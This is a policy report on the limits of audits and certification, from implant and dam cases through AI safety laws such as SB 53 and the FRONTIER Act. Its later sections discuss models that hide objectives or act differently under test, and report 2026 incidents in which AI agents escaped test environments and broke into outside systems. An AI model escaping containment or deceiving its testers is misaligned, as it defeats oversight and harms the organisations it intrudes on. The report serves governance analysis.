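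Most of the harm arose because nobody checked the gel, and the vague duty made that omission easier to defend. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which gave the certifier a reason not to look too hard, but the rulings concern what it should have checked and do not establish why it didn't. EU rules adopted in 2017 now require certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to such manufacturers every five years. This requirement is precise and fairly easy to enforce, but a certifier that looks only at the procedures manual during the visit could still miss the use of the wrong gel.

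### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, killing 272 people, counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the dam had been declared stable by a company that the mine's owner, Vale, had hired: the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland. A mining company must submit such a declaration to the regulator twice a year and stop operating any dam without one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

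The declaration relied on an engineering calculation:

safety factor = strength of the dam ÷ strength it needs to stay standing

Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD based its certification of the dam on a safety factor of 1.09. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail, so 1.09 meant that the dam's calculated strength was 9 percent above the minimum. The dam could fail if the engineers had overestimated its strength by more than that. A court in Munich plans to have a professor of geotechnical engineering judge whether 1.09 was enough.

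The rule for relief valves specifies both the measurement and the threshold, but the parties at Brumadinho still disagree about how high the safety factor had to be before an engineer could call the dam "stable". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TÜV SÜD's employees saw that the dam did not reach the necessary safety factor and then switched to new, faulty methods of calculation. If so, the assessor itself looked for a method that would give a lenient reading, as a client does when it shops among assessors.

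The commercial pressure was unusually direct, because refusing to sign the declaration would have stopped a client's operations. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that internal documents from May 2018, cited in the civil claim, show employees warning that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused. State prosecutors in Brazil allege that the declaration was false and that TÜV SÜD's employees gave in to pressure from Vale. They also say that other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam.

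TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that qualified engineers in Brazil followed the law and the technical standards, and that the German parent company was not involved. It also says that an official inspection in November 2018 raised no safety concerns, but that inspection is fairly weak evidence of stability. An expert panel engaged by Vale's lawyers concluded in 2019 that the waste in the dam had suddenly lost its strength and behaved like a liquid, without visible warning signs. An inspector walking along the dam might have seen nothing wrong, which made the calculation more important.

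No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD was at fault. In Munich, relatives, survivors and two municipalities are claiming about €600 million under Brazilian law. The court began questioning TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo reports that it is not expected to rule before 2027. Munich's prosecutors have been investigating since 2019 but have not brought charges, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, and the time limit for prosecution may expire.

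In Brazil, criminal hearings against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026. They will continue until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury (Agência Brasil, 2026). In April 2026 a higher court reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, bringing the number of accused to 16, according to *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*.

If the prosecutors are right, TÜV SÜD's engineers signed the declaration mainly because of commercial pressure, and disagreement over how much margin counts as "stable" made it easier for them to give in. If TÜV SÜD is right that its engineers honestly applied accepted standards, those standards may have allowed too little margin, and a more independent assessor might have signed the same declaration.

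### Ready-made audit evidence

Software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence for a security audit. A tool might connect to a client's systems, check that employees use a second proof of identity when they log in, and save the result for the assessor. Much of this is sensible, since a computer can check 500 accounts every night while a human assessor samples 20 once a year. But the same product may provide policies, meeting minutes and answers that the client only has to approve, and the vendor may also recommend an auditor.

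In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, an American compliance start-up, of faking compliance work. According to the summary of the allegations in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve fabricated evidence for ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a service company's controls. It allegedly then sent its customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. deepdelver's *Delve* claims that the fabricated material included evidence of board meetings that never took place.

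Inc. reported that Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, publicly disputed the claims and said its clients' reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Even so, several clients announced that they were moving to competitors.

Delve's explanation for the identical wording is plausible. Two small software companies can honestly adopt the same password policy, and their auditors have little reason to describe it differently. Identical wording is much more suspicious when it describes events, such as problems found in a test or a directors' discussion in March. The allegations are still unproven, and a search for copied sentences would not settle them. An investigator would need to ask the directors whether they met and compare the test results with the clients' own systems.

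The arrangement would create a conflict of interest even if every document were genuine. Suppose a vendor sends an audit firm 300 clients a year. Failing one of them puts a small fee at risk, but if the vendor objects, the firm could lose all 300. The client may never have looked for a lenient auditor and may sincerely believe it bought a proper audit, but according to IANS, it could still be the one facing legal liability if its certificate turns out to be worthless.

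## What AI developers and their auditors are asked to attest

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI requires a company's chief executive to certify that a model is safe. Developers of the most capable models must publish documents about catastrophic risk, which the laws define roughly as the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or enormous damage. Outsiders check some of these documents and may soon check more. The most detailed plan for such checks is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Congress has not passed.

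| Document | Status | What the developer provides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus filings on ownership | No audit required |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Legislature passed it; awaiting signature in June 2026 | Much the same | Independent audits from 2028 |
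| EU code of practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | A framework and a report on each model for the regulator | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls and a board committee | Auditors or evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A published framework and a report on each new model | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

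### The laws in American states and Europe

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the New York and Illinois measures closely follow SB 53. California allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations.

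SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A company that announces it follows its framework is therefore making something close to an attestation, because the state can hold it responsible if the claim is false. But responsibility falls on the company rather than on a named executive who had to ask questions before signing.

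In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe how they had verified compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Illinois' main addition is the independent audit of large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 315 has no system for licensing the auditors. Virginia considered one in 2026 but instead passed a law ordering a study of the idea.

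The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that declines to sign it must satisfy the regulator another way. Companies that sign agree to write down their own criteria for acceptable risk and to explain, in a report on each model, why its risks meet them. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code doesn't require an executive to certify personally that a model is safe. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

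### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on the oversight of advanced AI. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, internal teams deal with the risks identified, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. This closely resembles the arrangement for financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley, with the new board committee in the role of the audit committee.

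Desai's account has no counterpart to several parts of the older Sarbanes-Oxley system. Under that law, the chief executive and the chief financial officer sign certificates, a definition of "material weakness" limits what they can call effective, and a public regulator inspects the auditors. DeFond and Lennox found that these inspections had good results. A company could copy all four layers of the accord and still have an auditor whose work nobody checks.

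Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring a firm with no other ties to it and letting the firm examine everything, or by hiring the consultants who designed its controls and asking them to look at only a few. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors. Her point about the missing definitions is still a good one, because a reader who knows only that an assessment took place cannot tell which kind it was.

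### When the FRONTIER Act counts a risk as acceptable

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest way to write that down is:

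expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

Suppose a developer expects a model to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the expected harm is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3 percent chance, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the model should pass.

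The bill defines a catastrophe more precisely, though the definition does not cover how likely one is. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model must have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

It makes sense to weigh benefits, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably forbid every powerful model, including one that could speed up the search for a cancer drug. But the comparison can also excuse developers from adopting worthwhile safeguards. In the example with a 1 percent risk, a safeguard costing $1 million might cut the expected harm from $100 billion to $50 billion. Almost anyone would want the developer to buy it, but the definition doesn't require this because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

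A developer can also pass by raising its estimate of the benefits. It knows more than anyone about its plans for the model and has strong reasons to be optimistic about them. The people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk, and the definition includes no rule for weighing one group's benefits against the other's risk.

### The annual audit

The bill imposes two kinds of outside check. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

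Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did.

The auditor must use "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". In financial auditing, "generally accepted" refers to standards that an auditor can look up, and companies under section 404 could use COSO's framework. The FRONTIER Act names nothing comparable for AI. If it becomes law, the first auditors will largely decide what is generally accepted, and the developers who hire them will influence that decision.

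Developers may also stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents, to protect trade secrets and security. This is understandable when a leaked document could help someone steal a model, but without notes, it will be hard for anyone to check later whether the auditor's conclusion followed from the evidence.

### The licensed verifier

The second check applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to achieve acceptable mitigation, and reports at least every six months.

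An annual audit can reveal that a developer ignored its framework, while a verifier can object that the framework would not prevent a disaster even if everybody followed it. These problems correspond to the two kinds of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have required a verifier for all large developers. Under the July bill, a developer with $2 billion in revenue could faithfully follow a useless framework and still get a clean audit.

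The verifier's lead partner signs each assessment report. Under section 5(f), the partner certifies by signing that the report is accurate and complete in all material respects, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations, but does not certify that the model is safe.

A second signature comes closer to an attestation of safety. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether these actions are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The opinion can cover work that the developer has only promised. Suppose a verifier recommends better protection against model theft, and the developer says it will install new hardware by March. In December, the verifier could honestly call the plan adequate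 even though the model could still be stolen.

The developer then sends the Commerce Department its own report, which includes the verifier's opinion. No officer has to sign it. If the report contains a material misrepresentation or omission, the company can be fined up to $1 million a day. The verifier sends each assessment to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one.

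### What a false signature would cost

Section 8 of the bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to order that a model be restricted or suspended if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's only criminal penalty is for willfully violating such an order or directing someone else to violate it, and is unrelated to certificates. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley sets the same maximums for an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report.

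Under the bill, an executive could thus go to prison for running a model after an order to stop, but not for having claimed that it was safe. Another federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government about a material fact, and it might still apply to the executive or to a verifier. The bill also prohibits developers from knowingly making false statements in the public reports that accompany new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations carry a civil penalty for the developer.

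Verifiers have much less to fear from lawsuits. If a catastrophe occurs, victims can sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they can show "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence. By law, a verifier that met its obligations and followed the regulations has not committed willful misconduct. Under these rules, a verifier would not be liable for an oversight like TÜV Rheinland's failure to question PIP's gel purchases.

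Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might accept the work, because one disaster could cost a firm more than it is worth. The immunity may also spare verifiers some defensive paperwork. But it makes following the procedure a complete defence, so a verifier that worries mainly about lawsuits has little reason to check anything the procedure doesn't require.

Under the bill, the department must still revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every weakness they can imagine. A verifier that makes 200 recommendations is more likely to have covered the problem that later occurs, but the developer may have trouble telling which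 recommendations are important.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The July text would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could block audits like those in Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let state laws stand if they protected people better than the federal law. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

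Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on the safety of advanced models, but considers the timing uncertain because the president belongs to the other party. Who signs what could easily change before any law passes.

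### A standard that the developer can rewrite

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both make it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework, so a specific promise can expose it to penalties. An auditor can catch a company skipping a test if the company wrote "we will test every model for its ability to help make a virus before we release it", but not easily if it wrote "we will conduct such tests as we consider appropriate". Because a violation of the second promise is very hard to catch, a lawyer who wants to protect the company will recommend that wording.

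The bill limits this freedom by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks. How much that helps depends on the regulations. A rule that every framework must contain a threshold for dangerous capabilities would still let each developer choose its own level, just as ISO 14001 lets a certified paint factory choose its own target for solvent emissions.

A developer can also change a promise after making it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it dropped this commitment and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk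 reports.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If the most cautious developer stopped while the others continued, the least cautious ones would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its chance to study the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that a company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

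These are serious reasons. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so, and a rule against ever weakening a framework would lead developers to promise very little. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing is hard, and pausing is hardest when competitors are close behind. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in that situation. People who had relied on the pledge learned that it would last only as long as the company thought it wise.

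An auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance in March 2026 would have used the new policy. If the company had trained a model that month without safeguards that only the old policy required, the auditor could truthfully have reported full compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that changed its policy in this way would have to publish its reasons within 30 days but would not need permission. A licensed verifier could object that the revised framework was inadequate, but only at the very largest developers.

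### 38 commitments out of 40

An invented example shows how little "substantially complied" can tell a reader. A developer's framework contains 40 commitments, and an auditor finds that the developer met 38 of them:

share of commitments met = 38 ÷ 40 = 95%

Most people would call 95 percent substantial. But suppose the framework as a whole was meant to prevent 1,000 expected deaths, and the two unmet commitments account for 700 of them. One was to test whether the model could help an amateur to make a dangerous virus. The other was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal in order to run a copy. The remaining 38 include staff training, an annual review and a page where the public can report problems. Weighted by the harm they were meant to prevent, the result is very different:

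share of expected harm covered = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

A rival that kept only the two important commitments out of the 40 in the same framework would have a compliance rate of 5 percent but would cover 70 percent of the expected harm. An auditor who counted commitments would pass the first developer and fail the rival. The first developer could improve its score by adding 40 easy commitments and keeping them all. It would then have met 78 out of 80, or 97.5 percent, without preventing any more harm.

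Nobody knows how many deaths each commitment would prevent. Commitments also overlap, because a stolen model is less dangerous if it cannot help anyone make a virus. Two auditors might agree that the developer broke two commitments but disagree about whether those commitments accounted for 7 or 70 percent of the expected harm. The FRONTIER Act does not define "substantially complied", so either auditor could defend signing.

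The auditor would also have to describe any material deviations, and a good auditor would certainly mention the missing virus tests and the poorly protected weights. The public might not learn of them, because the developer may redact parts of the published report to protect its security, and it would have a legitimate reason to hide a gap that thieves could exploit. The bill is inconsistent about what the government would see. One clause requires developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact, while another gives the department access only to the redacted audit report.

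Under section 404, a finance director with 39 sound controls and one material weakness cannot call her controls effective. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, so an auditor could list the missing virus tests as a material deviation and still conclude, in the same signed report, that the developer had substantially complied.

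## What AI safety documents and audits have shown so far

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so there are no audits under it to study yet. The longest record of compulsory AI audits covers software that employers use to sort job applications. New York City has required outside audits of some of these tools since July 2023.

### New York City's hiring audits

Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races by calculating an impact ratio:

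impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. But New York City set no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 meets the audit requirement once it posts the number.

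The vague part of the law is who needs an audit. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60 percent of the weight in each decision therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same tool's score 45 percent and the interview 55 percent doesn't. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer that decides it is exempt.

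In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because the public cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit has broken the law. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result.

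Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. But an auditor quoted by NYSSCPA (2024), New York's society of accountants, said many employers argued that they were not covered because their tool did not entirely replace human decisions. That is a poor argument, since the law also covers tools that substantially assist those decisions.

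Employers with bad results also had a reason not to post them. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer's lawyer might reasonably worry more about publishing a bad audit than about the fine.

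Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The audits often lacked data on applicants' race or sex and used measures that did not match how employers used the tools. For software that gives each candidate a score, for example, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that stage is 0.33, which an auditor could miss while following the city's method exactly.

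The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent of those about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

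The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and data. The department had taken the companies from academic researchers' and civil liberties campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so it was checking employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them, and it still seems to have missed most of the problems.

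The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had barely looked for any. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her won't complain about it. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

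The law may still have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Applicants benefited only if the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

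### Scoring the frontier AI frameworks

An AI developer writes many of the promises that it must keep, much as an employer in New York decides whether the law applies to it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks in which 12 companies set out these promises. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. Companies earned more points for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

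Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. Because the benchmark was deliberately demanding, it is more useful to compare these low scores with that of a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. That company would score 54 percent, three times the median, so a typical developer could improve a lot by borrowing from its competitors.

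The companies did worse on analysing and evaluating risk. Even a company that copied all the best provisions in that area would score only 39 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

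Some frameworks also became vaguer while the researchers were studying them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. Elon Musk's xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. The researchers acknowledged that the companies might have improved their internal practice, but the vaguer wording made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

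The scores measure the quality of documents rather than safety, so a careful developer with a short framework would do badly. A developer could also earn points by promising to test for dangerous capabilities and then set the threshold too high to catch any. Developers did not always keep their promises, either. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before its February 2026 revision.

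A ranking like this encourages companies to write more, which could just make their documents longer. The threat of fines under SB 53 instead encourages them to promise less.

Few companies had promised a thorough outside check. G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it complied with its framework. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

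### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some developers have turned to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation must set a policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and review how well the management system works. Certification works as it does for older ISO standards.

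An assessor can check that a developer has a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and that staff followed it for a sample of models. The standard doesn't limit how much help a model may give to someone making a weapon, or specify how likely a disaster must be before the developer has to stop. As with ISO 27001, the company decides how much risk to accept.

There appears to be no published study of whether certified developers have fewer incidents or safer models than others. Such a study would face the same selection problem as research on older ISO standards, with far fewer companies to compare. Anthropic announced that it had obtained the certificate in January 2025, and its models were involved in one of the testing incidents of 2026. That is only one case, and it may not be a failure of certification, because the certificate's scope may not have included such tests.

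### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 gave a concrete example of the trouble with vague promises. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, published with the model, says this was the first model OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and that the company was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold and was acting as a precaution.

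Within days of a model release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against them deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

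OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work on its own for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But it also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the report released with the model.

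OpenAI's position has some merit. A model that can find security flaws but needs constant direction is less likely to get out of control than one that can pursue a plan alone for days, so a company might sensibly reserve its most expensive safeguards for the second kind. OpenAI had also applied the "High" label as a precaution, before it was sure that the model qualified.

Still, OpenAI published its clarification at the same time as the model that depended on it. An auditor would question a finance director who said in December that "every payment" in her control manual had meant "every foreign payment". The system card also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". That need not contradict OpenAI's claim about autonomy, because users could steer the model as it worked, but it shows how much depended on the company's definition of autonomy.

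An independent auditor might not have settled the matter. She could have established which safeguards were running on 5 February, but she would still have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence while being paid by the company that wrote it. A regulator or a court could give a binding answer, but neither appears to have published one.

A similar argument broke out in September over GPT-6 Astra. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it was to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published these ratings for Astra or for two earlier releases. The article is a Romanian account of a Fortune story, *OpenAI may have violated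 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework had no separate assessment of loss of control. Anyone can check the published reports for a rating, so a missing rating should be easier to judge than a missing safeguard, though outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rated the models privately. OpenAI's response also leaves it unclear which of its two frameworks it has to follow.

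The Midas Project says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to break their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns against such lapses and looks for them, so we can't use its list of cases to estimate how often companies keep their promises. Checking every commitment in a random sample of releases would be a fairer test.

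### What testing a model can and cannot show

A developer that runs every test it promised may still learn less than its report implies. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes between the kinds of claim that testers can support by observing a model's behaviour. If a model finds a security flaw when a tester asks it to, the test shows that the model is capable of finding one. Tests can also put reasonable bounds on bias, or on how a model copes with unusual inputs.

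Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective or will not deceive its users. A model that hides the objective whenever somebody is testing it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' theorem makes the point more precise:

odds of a hidden objective after a pass = odds before × (P₁ ÷ P₀)

If a model with a hidden objective and a model without one would both pass every test, the tester learns nothing from a pass, however many tests she runs. But suppose the model with a hidden objective has an independent 5 percent chance of failing each test, and the model without one always passes. The first model then has only about a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a hidden objective.

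How much a safety test shows depends on how well the model can recognise that it is being tested. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which AI models distinguished tests from real use. This puts testers closer to the position of TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits to the breast-implant maker PIP in advance. Running more tests that the model can recognise would add little evidence about how it behaves in real use.

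Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside models. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal signals. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Independent assessors rarely have the access to models that probing requires. Probe results could also mislead, because a developer might train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is the more general danger that internal evidence could become as unreliable as the evidence it replaces.

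Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 laws and other instruments in their survey against the original texts, and they overstate what the laws demand. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish and follow their frameworks, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu's warning applies better to readers who assume that a long list of passed tests proves more than it does.

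The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that society may not need proof that a model is honest. A bank doesn't have to establish that every clerk is honest if no clerk can move money without a colleague's approval. Similarly, a developer could assume that its model might be deceptive, restrict what it can reach, monitor what it does and require a person to approve dangerous actions. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can limit risk, but only while the controls work. An assessor would have to test the restrictions, which is easier than establishing whether a model is deceptive. The events of 2026 suggest that developers can get the restrictions wrong too.

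### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude models had left their testing environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Both companies had published frameworks meant to control catastrophic risk.

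Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks described containment, such as security against the theft of a model, more precisely than most other safeguards. A company that copied the best provisions would have scored 74 percent on containment. For safeguards against loss of control, a related but different problem, the median score was 6 percent, and developers mostly described research they hoped to do. Security teams have far less experience containing a capable AI agent than protecting computer networks from thieves, which they have done for decades.

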